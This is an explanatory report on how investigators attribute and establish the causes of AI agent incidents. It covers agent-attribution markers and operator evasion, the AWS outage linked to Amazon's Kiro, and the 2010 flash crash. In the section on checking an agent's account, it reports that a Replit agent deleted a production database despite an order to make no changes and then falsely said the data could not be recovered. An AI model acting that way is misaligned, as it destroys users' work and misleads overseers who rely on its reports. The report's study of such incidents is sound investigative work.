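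According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to keep, among other things, model weights, network logs, rejected actions and tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct the agent's steps and reasoning. With time stamps, METR would not have had to estimate when most actions happened. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from another family cross-check them. They also want developers to investigate whether similar agents were involved.

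Good evidence is especially important because AI agents can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator who has lost the original records may be unable to recreate the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, identified this variability as an obstacle to forensic work.

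Under the practices, developers should also notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including those whose systems were only used to reach the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the security staff of those affected. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents took over. The transcripts could fill gaps in an affected company's own logs.

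The practices are not legally binding, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It also advises companies to reconcile the practices in advance with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules. A company that promises customers it will delete data quickly cannot also keep every transcript in case it matters later.

None of the ten practices in National Law Review's summary would let outside systems identify the agents that reach them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises this omission and recommends using the receiving system's own log as independent evidence. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor and may have a commercial interest, but Hugging Face's records did provide an independent check on OpenAI's transcripts.

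The definition also excludes harm caused by an agent that does exactly what it is told. The café chain's agent followed its instructions and stayed within its permissions, so the late flour would not count as a control incident or even a near-miss.

For incidents that qualify, Eurasia Review proposes a short common record that organisations could share across borders. It would set out the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, the evidence, how the operator detected and contained the activity, any effects on third parties, and the conditions for restarting. The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intentions, and the agent's own explanation could not replace logs and accounts from the people affected. An operator could complete most of the record from its own files, but to describe the effects on third parties it would usually have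 to identify them and ask them.

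## Planted markers that trace an unlabelled agent to its owner

When an agent without an identifier harasses someone, the victim may have no idea who runs it, even after saving every message. Many agents send what they read to a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Google, which records each model call against an account. But the vendor cannot see what the agent does in the world, and a complaint that an agent sent threats doesn't give it enough information to find the right session among millions.

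*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent attribution" for the problem of finding the operator responsible for an observed interaction. In this method, an investigator plants a trace that the agent carries into the vendor's records, whereas the German wiki researchers had to work from traces the agents happened to leave.

### How a marker reaches the vendor

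One of the paper's examples is an agent with instructions to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until customers feel harassed, perhaps without its owner noticing. Suppose that a gym runs such an agent, and a former member complains to a consumer protection agency. The tracing would go as follows:

1. The agency replies to the agent on the member's behalf, includes a reference code that exists nowhere else, and notes the time, 14:05.
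2. The agent's software passes the reply to the hosted model so that the model can write the next message. The code is now in the vendor's log.
3. The agency gives the code and the time to the vendor, or to several vendors if it does not know which one hosts the model.
4. The vendor searches the sessions that were active around 14:05, finds the code and looks up the account.
5. The vendor warns the gym or suspends the account itself, or gives the account details to the agency if the law allows it.

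If the agent does not accept replies, the agency can put markers on pages or files that it expects the agent to read next and record when the agent opens them. This requires a good guess about which pages or files the agent will open. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully tested this version.

A code works as long as the agent passes on what it reads without changing it. Some operators may try to avoid tracing, so the paper proposes markers that the agent needs for its task, which makes the agent less useful if they are removed. Some are features of a text, such as its writing style or the kind of organisation a web page seems to belong to. The vendor finds them with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each feature. Innocent texts can have the same features, so the investigator plants several, chosen at random from a longer list, and the vendor reports a match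 only if it finds at least a set number of them.

### Three tests

The communication test used chats and forum threads that a language model had written for 42 scenarios. Half the scenarios were benign, such as customer support, and half were malicious, such as scams. The web test used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. In the cyber test, an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, tried to solve 15 hacking exercises. Only this test had a working agent using tools to pursue a task.

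When chats reached the model unchanged, the vendor's search found nearly all the codes, with almost no false matches. On web pages, even ordinary agents can lose a marker, because many strip a page down before giving it to the model. Under the harshest of seven common clean-up methods, every type of code in the visible text still got through more than 60% of the time. Codes survived much less often when operators tried to avoid tracing, and in the chats only about a fifth did.

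The results for planted features were better under those conditions:

| Test | Features planted | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator tried to avoid tracing | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | about 100% | 82% | about 0% |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 5 | 100% | 84–97% | 3.8% |

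The range in the last row depends on how much the operator knew about the list of possible features. That row is also the least certain. Its detection rates are all multiples of 1/32, so they probably come from only 32 sessions, and the false-positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions. Chocron and colleagues say they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed, which tends to make results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

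The cyber test also measured how much less often the agent succeeds when its operator tries to avoid tracing. When the operator's software tried to remove planted codes, the agent's successes fell from 23 in 45 attempts to 4 in 45, far too large a drop to be chance. With planted features, success fell only from 42% to 31%, a difference that could easily arise by chance in 45 attempts. The claim that evasion ruins the agent is therefore well supported for codes in these exercises, but only weakly supported for features. According to the paper's security analysis, the loss in performance should be measured in each deployment.

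Nobody has yet tried the method on a real vendor's logs. In the researchers' tests on up to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, which is encouraging for larger logs. They acknowledge that they used few model families. The classifier for chats ran on the same model that had written the chats, so it may do worse on conversations between real people and other models.

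### How rare a false match has to be

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than for a monitor that looks for rare incidents, because the vendor wants a single session. If N innocent sessions were active in the search window, and each has a probability f of matching by accident, the vendor should expect N × f false matches. If the search finds the right session with probability d, the chance that any given match is the right one is roughly

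d / (d + N × f)

Suppose that a million innocent sessions were active (an invented number) and that the search always finds the right one, so d = 1.

| False-positive rate | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8%, as in the hacking exercises | 38,000 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 1%, as in the chats | 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in 2 |
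| 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | about 95% |

So a vendor with a million active sessions needs a false-match rate far below one in a million before it can treat a single match as reliable. If the agency asks five vendors of that size, the rate must be five times lower, because four of them can return only false matches. Narrowing the time window reduces false matches in proportion to the number of sessions it covers. At a rate of 1%, cutting the window from a million sessions to 10,000 would leave 100 false matches.

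The web result also leaves the false-match rate uncertain. The researchers checked about 7,000 unmarked pages. Even if none matched, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 7,000, which would mean more than 400 false matches in a million sessions.

The vendor can lower the rate by demanding more features. In a larger chat experiment, with 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, the researchers set the classifier so that each feature would appear by mistake in 0.5% of unmarked conversations. Nine features were enough to show the trade-off. If false detections are independent, the probability of at least m among nine is roughly the number of ways to choose m features times 0.005ᵐ:

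- for two features, 36 × 0.005² = 0.0009, or about 900 false matches in a million
- for four features, 126 × 0.005⁴ ≈ 0.00000008, or about one false match in 13 million

The second rate would be good enough for the example. But requiring four features instead of two reduced the share of marked conversations found from 92% to 47% against the best-informed operators in the experiment. The calculation is also optimistic, because features tend to occur together. A customer who writes like a lawyer is probably also more likely to cite rules and deadlines. The paper therefore does not assume that features are independent. The researchers would need tens of millions of unmarked conversations to confirm a rate of one in 13 million directly.

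A vendor could estimate how many false matches its search produces by running the same search on sessions from the day before the agency planted any markers, since every match from that day must be false. This would mean searching another day of innocent people's sessions.

Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor rank the matches and give a short list to human reviewers, rather than let a match trigger punishment automatically. Security teams handle alerts from intrusion detectors in much the same way. The proposal is sensible, but it works only if the right session reliably ranks near the top.

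### What a match establishes

A long random code will practically never match by accident, but it can still turn up in the wrong session if somebody copies it. The gym's former member might paste the exchange into a chatbot and ask how to make the messages stop. If the same vendor hosts that chatbot, the search will also find the victim's account. Other people's agents may also read a marker on a public page. The vendor can usually identify the right session because its log also contains what the model wrote, which should include the messages that the victim received.

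US investigators have already used text from both sides of a conversation in this way. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first publicly known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. The administrator of websites hosting child sexual abuse material had told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and the answers he had received. Investigators requested the account behind those exchanges, and OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the request included long and specific answers. The investigators had not planted any of the text, but OpenAI's search was much like a search for a planted marker.

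Even a correct match identifies only an account. The paper mentions platforms such as Vapi, where customers build telephone agents around other companies' models. If the platform makes the model calls through its own account, the vendor's records identify only the platform, and the investigator must then ask the platform which customer ran the agent. An attacker may also have hijacked the account owner's agent with hidden instructions on a web page. Chocron and colleagues argue that investigators still need to find the account even then, but the owner may be another victim.

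A match also does not show what difference the agent made. In the café example, a marker could lead the wholesaler to the account behind the order, but it would not explain why the flour was late. The bakery could not have planted a marker because it never communicated with the agent.

### When the method can be used

The agent has to be active when the investigator plants the marker. The moderator of DseWiki could have tried planting one in June, but the agents had long since left by the time outside researchers published their findings.

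This kind of tracing also requires the model to run on a vendor's servers, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no vendor log to search. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often accept the risk of being logged to get the most capable models. They cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The report is evidence that some attackers use hosted models, but it cannot show how many don't, because Anthropic can observe only attackers who use its own models.

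The vendor must also keep the records and be willing to search them. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, fits the protocol awkwardly in three places:

- A request must "unambiguously identify" the account concerned, whereas the agency is asking because it does not know the account. A unique code and a time might be enough. OpenAI had a similar rule in 2025 and apparently still complied with the ChatGPT warrant. A list of features that matches thousands of sessions almost certainly would not be.
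- OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. Without a request, it may not keep the records at all, so the agency has to act quickly.
- OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this. The protocol assumes that the vendor will not alert the operator, so in a criminal case the agency would probably need a court order for secrecy as well.

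Private victims can use civil subpoenas, which OpenAI accepts for user data. OpenAI again notifies the user first where this is legally possible and appropriate.

### Who may ask for a search

In the protocol, only an authority registered with the vendor can request a search, so victims must report to one. The vendor authenticates each request and keeps a record that others can audit. Chocron and colleagues say this arrangement limits the number of searches and stops anonymous people from using the system to unmask others. The vendor can refuse a request, or deal with the operator without revealing the operator's name to anyone.

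These safeguards are reasonable, but they depend heavily on who qualifies as an authority. In the paper, commercial entities qualify as well as the police. A shop that wanted to know which competitor was checking its prices could report the competitor's agent as abusive traffic, and the vendor would have to judge whether the complaint was genuine.

The vendor also has to search many people's sessions to find one. Pfefferkorn compares this kind of request with warrants that asked Google for everyone who had searched for a particular address. Such a warrant could cover an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. She thinks the ChatGPT warrant avoided this problem because it concerned one user, for whom investigators already had ample evidence. A search for a unique code could meet the same standard. A search for a writing style would be much closer to the Google warrants,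 since it could return many people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

US law on such searches is unsettled. A Homeland Security affidavit seeking ChatGPT records cites the Stored Communications Act, which governs when investigators can obtain stored messages from technology companies. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, infers that the Homeland Security agent who wrote the affidavit regarded prompts and answers as communications covered by the Act, but finds the affidavit evasive on some points.

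Government requests to OpenAI for user data are growing quickly. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024. OpenAI reported 309 for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026. These figures do not show how many requests began with a piece of text and no named account.

Even accurate matching could be misused. An authority could put a unique code on a page about a protest or an abortion clinic and identify every account whose agent had read it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court to resist a warrant over prompts about such subjects. Under the protocol, the vendor would have to decide whether to resist each request.

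## The AWS outage linked to Kiro: agent, engineer or permissions

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down after Amazon staff used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The agent, the staff and the service were all Amazon's, so nobody needed an identifier or planted marker to find the operator. The dispute is about what caused the outage.

### The two accounts

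The *Financial Times* first reported the story on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. In mid-December, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

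Amazon published a reply in which it called the interruption "brief" and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. GeekWire reports that the region was in mainland China. The AWS outage of October 2025 was much larger and, according to The Standard, disrupted Reddit and Snapchat.

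The 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. In its reply, Amazon disputes other parts of the article in detail but gives no duration, which is mild evidence that the figure is roughly right. The exact date is also uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists 15 December but marks it as approximate.

The reply also leaves open whether Kiro deleted anything. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon thus concedes that Kiro was involved, but the claim that it deleted anything still rests on anonymous sources.

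The *Financial Times* described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the Cost Explorer outage, but this is weak evidence that no customers were harmed. A customer who can't open a spending chart will often try again the next day, and one who notices an expensive mistake half a day late might never connect the delay with the outage.

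### Four comparisons, four causes

The two accounts compare the outage with different alternatives. Suppose that the newspaper's sources are right and Kiro did delete the environment.

| Alternative | Would the outage still have happened? | Cause it points to |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer does the job by hand with the same permissions | Not if the engineer would have left the environment in place | Kiro's choice |
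| Kiro works under a role that cannot delete the environment | Not unless Kiro found another way to break it | The permissions |
| A second person has to approve the deletion | Not if that person would have refused | The missing review |
| Nobody changes anything that day | Not unless the system would have failed anyway | The decision to make the change |

**An engineer with the same permissions.** Amazon argues that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool" or with manual action. That is true, but the comparison depends on what an engineer *would* have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kiro deletes a live environment in 1 of 100 such jobs and engineers do so in 1 of 1,000. An engineer could make the same mistake, but at least 90% of Kiro's deletions would not have happened if an engineer had done the job:

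(0.01 − 0.001) / 0.01 = 0.9

Amazon also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if a careful study found equal rates, it would not show whether an engineer would also have deleted the environment in December. The rates could be equal because Kiro and engineers delete live environments on the same jobs, so that using Kiro makes no difference, or because they do so equally often on entirely different jobs, so that an engineer would have avoided every one of Kiro's deletions. A more informative test would be to give several engineers the same task on a copy of the same system and see whether any of them deletes it.

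Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the expected permissions would also have allowed the engineer to delete the environment, correcting the role would not have prevented the deletion. Amazon has not published the expected permissions or the ones the engineer had, so it is unclear whether the difference mattered.

AWS could also have left the engineer's permissions alone and given the agent fewer. AWS now lets companies do this with an access rule that refuses an agent's request while allowing the same request from a person. The rule relies on a label that an agent's request carries when it passes through certain servers that AWS manages, so it would not catch an agent that ran an ordinary command in the engineer's own terminal. Narrowing the engineer's role would have been up to whoever set up that role, while giving the agent fewer permissions would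 have been up to whoever decided that agents should inherit their users' permissions.

After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers rely on. The Decoder thinks this is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. But a reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so Amazon had reason to add the review whichever was at fault. The new rule does suggest that Amazon thinks a review would have helped.

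Comparing the outage with what would have happened if no change had been made matters to a customer who wants to know why the chart was missing. It is less useful to engineers, who have to keep making changes. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue, so leaving the system alone might also have caused problems.

All four answers can be true, because each is based on comparing the outage with a different alternative. If the outage needed Kiro's choice, the broad role, the missing review and the decision to make a change, each of them passes the but-for test and accounts for the whole outage. Assigning 40% to the agent and 60% to the engineer on this basis makes no sense, because the four effects add up to four outages and there was only one.

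Amazon's "user error" explanation is therefore compatible with the newspaper's account, but "not AI" is a stronger claim. Even if the outage required a badly configured role, it may also have depended on Kiro's choice. To support "not AI", Amazon would need evidence that an engineer would have done the same thing, and it has published none. A headline that blames only the agent is similarly weak, because the deletion might have failed if the role had had narrower permissions.

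The AI Incident Database has a field for the entity that reports present as the main cause, and for this outage a program filled it in with "AI". The field takes only one answer, so a count of AI incidents based on it would depend on which cause the press happened to emphasise. The same entry lists Cost Explorer among the AI systems implicated, although it was the service that went down.

The cause also depends on which outcome is being explained. Deleting the environment may explain why Cost Explorer went down, but not why the outage lasted 13 hours. If a tested recovery procedure could have restored the service in one hour, the lack of such a procedure accounts for the other 12, regardless of who or what deleted the environment.

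### What Amazon's own review method would ask

Amazon's reply mentions its Correction of Error process, which it uses to review incidents. As AWS describes it in *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, investigators ask why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on for about five rounds. When they arrive at human error, they have to ask why the error was possible.

The public reply traces the user error to the misconfigured role, but does not explain how the role came to be misconfigured or why nobody noticed. The environment's disappearance also has at least two good explanations, that Kiro chose to delete it and that the role allowed the deletion. An investigator who pursues only one will miss the causes of the other.

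The guide also calls for a timeline that explains any gap longer than 10 to 15 minutes, and for measurements of the harm to customers, including indirect harm. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem, which may contain all this. The guide describes the process as a way to find improvements, not to assign blame. A public reply to a newspaper has a different purpose and is not a substitute for that process.

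### When an approval is a real decision

A person can help cause an outage by giving an agent access in advance or by approving a particular step. The person who gives access doesn't know which of the permitted actions the agent will choose, while the person who approves a deletion knows, at least in principle, what is about to happen. Either decision can be a but-for cause of the outage, but the agent is still part of the causal chain, since nobody would have approved a deletion that it had not proposed.

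Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". Kiro's current public documentation describes a narrower approval requirement. In the default mode, Autopilot, the agent changes files immediately and the user can review them afterwards, according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*. Commands require approval unless the user has marked them as trusted. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes the same mode as running commands without approval at each step, and the two descriptions are consistent only if those commands are trusted. Both pages date from several months after the outage, and Amazon's engineers may have used a different setup, so the documentation cannot establish which actions Kiro needed approval for in December.

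They do show how an approval can exist without anyone having decided on the action. Kiro matches trusted commands by how they begin, so a user who trusts "npm *", the documentation's example, trusts every command that starts with "npm". By the same rule, an engineer who trusted "aws *" while Kiro was listing the contents of an environment would also have approved a later command to delete it. The documentation also describes a setting in which such trust lasts for the whole session. The record would show that the engineer had given permission, even though the engineer might never have seen the delete command.

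Reviewing a change afterwards helps only if someone can undo it. Kiro's revert function restores files on the user's machine, but it would not bring back a deleted cloud environment.

An approval is a real decision if the person would have refused a harmful proposal. Several kinds of record bear on this:

- what the screen showed, including the full command and whether the target was a live system
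- how long the person took to answer and how many other requests arrived in the same hour
- how often the person had refused or changed earlier proposals
- whether the person had the knowledge and authority to refuse this one

None of these is conclusive, since an expert may need only two seconds to recognise a safe command, and a reviewer who never refuses may have received only good proposals. A more direct test is to mix harmful proposals into the reviewers' normal work, on a system where they can do no damage. If reviewers reject 40 out of 50, a second approval would have had roughly an 80% chance of stopping the December deletion, provided the deletion would have looked about as suspicious as the planted proposals. If they accept all 50, the review makes no difference, and the name on an approval only identifies who was on duty.

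Sometimes a person takes every action and the agent only gives advice. Fortune (2026) reports on four serious incidents that hit Amazon's shopping website in a single week in March 2026, and on a case in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon acknowledges that one recent incident involved AI tools but calls its cause "unrelated to AI". If the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice, the advice was a but-for cause, even though the agent never touched the website. Amazon's description makes more sense if the engineer would have read the same outdated page without the agent. An investigator would want to know whether the engineer would have done so, and whether a person reading the page would have drawn the same conclusion as the agent.

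Amazon's internal view seems to have changed, or at least its wording did. Fortune (2026) describes a document prepared for a meeting about the shopping outages. An early version listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. The edit could have corrected a mistake or protected the company's reputation. Without knowing why it was made, we can conclude from the early version only that somebody at Amazon considered AI assistance worth listing.

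### Checking an agent's account against the system

An agent's account of what it did can be wrong, even about the present state of the system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his production database, which held the application's live records. As Lemkin recounted in posts on X, the agent then told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He tried it anyway and the data came back. Had he believed the agent, he would have recorded a temporary loss as a permanent one and perhaps spent days rebuilding records that still existed. The same caution applies to Kiro's reported decision to "delete and recreate the environment". Those words describe a plan, and an investigator would need AWS's request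 logs and the state of the environment afterwards to establish how much Kiro deleted and whether it recreated any of it.

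## The 2010 flash crash: complete trading records and a disputed cause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and then recovered within minutes, with no news to explain either movement. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes.

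Automated programs did much of the trading. They followed fixed rules and were far simpler than AI agents, but many acted at once and reacted to one another within fractions of a second. They also left better records than most AI agents do. In the market where the crash seems to have started, regulators could see every trade and the account on each side of it, so they had few problems with actor attribution. The cause is still in dispute.

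### The official account

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It pays out in cash and is worth $50 times the index. Someone who sells one when the index is at 1,150 gains $2,500 if the index falls to 1,100. A fund that owns many shares can therefore sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall.

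Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers trade with both. A market maker buys from whoever wants to sell and soon sells to whoever wants to buy, perhaps a quarter of an index point higher, earning $12.50 per contract. It avoids holding many contracts for long because the price could fall. High-frequency traders do much of this market making with very fast programs.

The official explanation comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions expressed no view on its findings. According to the report, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect shares it already owned. The report does not name the seller, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported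 that officials confirmed it was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company.

The company used a selling algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and controls when each is sent. It was programmed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it finished.

High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares, or units in SPY (a fund that tracks the same index), which spread the fall from futures to shares. When too few longer-term buyers appeared, high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, which the report calls a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010).

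The extra trading could also make the algorithm sell faster. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, which sets the algorithm's sales target for the next minute at 1,800. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts among themselves and raise the volume to 40,000 a minute, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new investor has arrived to buy.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* says the report distinguishes two liquidity crises, or shortages of willing buyers and sellers, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices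 at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### The exchange's objection

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, responded the next day. It pointed out that the order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline (CME Group, 2010). It also said the algorithm had sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising.

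The official figures support the last point. The fall was over by 2:45, when the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts, so the 40,000 it sold afterward cannot have caused the fall.

The percentages are less convincing because they include all the contracts that high-frequency traders traded back and forth. The official report instead counts the overall purchases and sales of longer-term investors. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts and the buyers bought only about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts were enough to account for the whole gap. Without the algorithm, if everyone else had traded exactly as they did, the sellers would have sold about 45,000 contracts, fewer than the buyers bought.

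CME has an interest in showing that its market worked properly, but its figures do not contradict the official ones. The disagreement is over which figures matter. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the official report that "there was no one culprit". He noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day and that buyers were already scarce when the order arrived.

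### What the account records showed

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They used the three earlier days to identify market makers, so that an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect how they classified it. They labelled the 16 most active market makers high-frequency traders. These 16 did about 34% of the trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

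They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or 6,000 together with the other market makers. That was too few to absorb the net 30,000 or so contracts that longer-term investors were selling. Other traders, probably including many arbitrageurs, bought most of those. These findings fit the official account well but don't independently support it, because the official report relied partly on an early version of the same research.

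Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in these traders' holdings with the price changes in that second and the previous 20. The relationship was almost the same while prices were falling as on the earlier days. Only one of about two dozen estimated differences was statistically significant, roughly what chance would produce. The relationship did change for the other market makers.

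High-frequency traders may still have affected the crash, even though they did little that was new compared with their usual behaviour. A program can follow the same rule every day and do harm only when buyers are scarce. Shortly before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. That would be a small amount on a normal morning, but it was nearly twice the number of contracts that buyers were still offering to take at 2:45:28. Comparing the crash with a market without high-frequency traders would require knowing who would have traded in their place.

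The researchers changed their wording as they revised the paper. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version makes no causal claim from comparing holdings with prices, on the grounds that each affects the other.

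### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, and alleged that his spoofing had contributed to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of letting anyone accept them. His program typically offered 2,400 contracts at prices slightly above the lowest asking price, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but a guilty plea can't establish whether, or how much, his orders affected the price.

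Kirilenko and colleagues could not settle this either, because their data contained only completed trades, and a spoofer intends to cancel orders before they are filled. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) could see the orders waiting at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini market, to the millisecond, but not who had placed them.

In the hour before the crash, they found many more offers to sell than to buy, but only at prices some distance from the current price. This fits the description of Sarao's program. The same pattern had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash, so it was not enough to cause one by itself.

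To estimate the effect of such orders on the price, Aldrich and colleagues took 34 trading days and fitted the equation

rₜ = β₀ + β₁dₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where rₜ is the price change over five seconds, dₜ₋₁ is the surplus of sell orders over buy orders in the preceding five seconds, and εₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. They measured the surplus in units of 2,400 contracts, so β₁ is the price change associated with one typical set of Sarao's orders.

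At the prices he used, β₁ was −0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points. Even if his orders had pushed the price down by that amount every five seconds for three and a half minutes, the total would have been about 0.6 basis points:

42 × 0.0135 ≈ 0.57

When Aldrich and colleagues left out 6 May, the estimate shrank to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that Sarao may simply have been very active on a day when prices fell for other reasons. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and argue that, even if he did, he could not have foreseen it.

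The calculation is good evidence against a direct effect, but it estimates an average over many five-second intervals, nearly all of them on days without a crash. A set of orders that normally has almost no effect could have a much larger one when buyers are about to withdraw. Aldrich and colleagues concede they cannot rule out that some programs monitored this kind of imbalance and helped drive other traders away by reacting to it.

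They favour the official explanation, that a large sale hit an already nervous market. They simulate a market with two fast traders and a third who represents everyone else, and show that such a sale could cause a crash. But a simulation like this can show only that a mechanism is possible, and they acknowledge that there are other possible explanations.

### A break between markets

In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) propose that the link between markets failed. Arbitrageurs normally let a seller in one market reach buyers in others. If they stop, the seller has to find buyers locally, and the price can fall much further. Menkveld and Yueshen had the large seller's trading records, as well as order data that Aldrich and colleagues describe as snapshots 25 milliseconds apart.

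By this account, the seller was partly a victim. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that E-minis at one point cost over 1% less than the equivalent units in SPY. He and Menkveld estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at such poor prices.

The timing suggests that the break in arbitrage explains only part of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues, citing Menkveld and Yueshen's research, put the break at about 2:44:27. By 2:44, according to FOW, the E-mini had already fallen by about 3%, more than half of its total fall. The break could have caused the final plunge, but something else must have started the decline. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that "we still don't understand the true cause".

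### Why the records do not settle the cause

No group of researchers had everything that the markets recorded.

| Study | Could see who was trading | Could see orders that nobody accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues | yes | no |
| Aldrich and colleagues | no | yes |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | the large seller only | yes, in snapshots |

Combining the datasets would help, particularly in identifying who responded to Sarao's orders, but it would not show what the traders would have done in other circumstances. Investigators would need to know the rules each program followed to work that out, and the official report describes only the large seller's. They would also have to predict what human traders would have done. CME Group told the US Senate in May 2010 that more than 9,000 user IDs had been active in the E-mini during the hour of the crash.

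The main weakness of subtracting the large order from the day's totals is that it leaves out these reactions. Some people sold because the price was falling, and others bought because it had become cheap. Without the order, there would probably have been fewer of these sellers and buyers, and nobody knows whether a gap between the two would have remained.

The subtraction also doesn't single out the large order, because removing any other sales totaling 30,000 contracts would close the gap too. Even without the large order, other sellers might have exhausted the buyers a little later and caused the crash.

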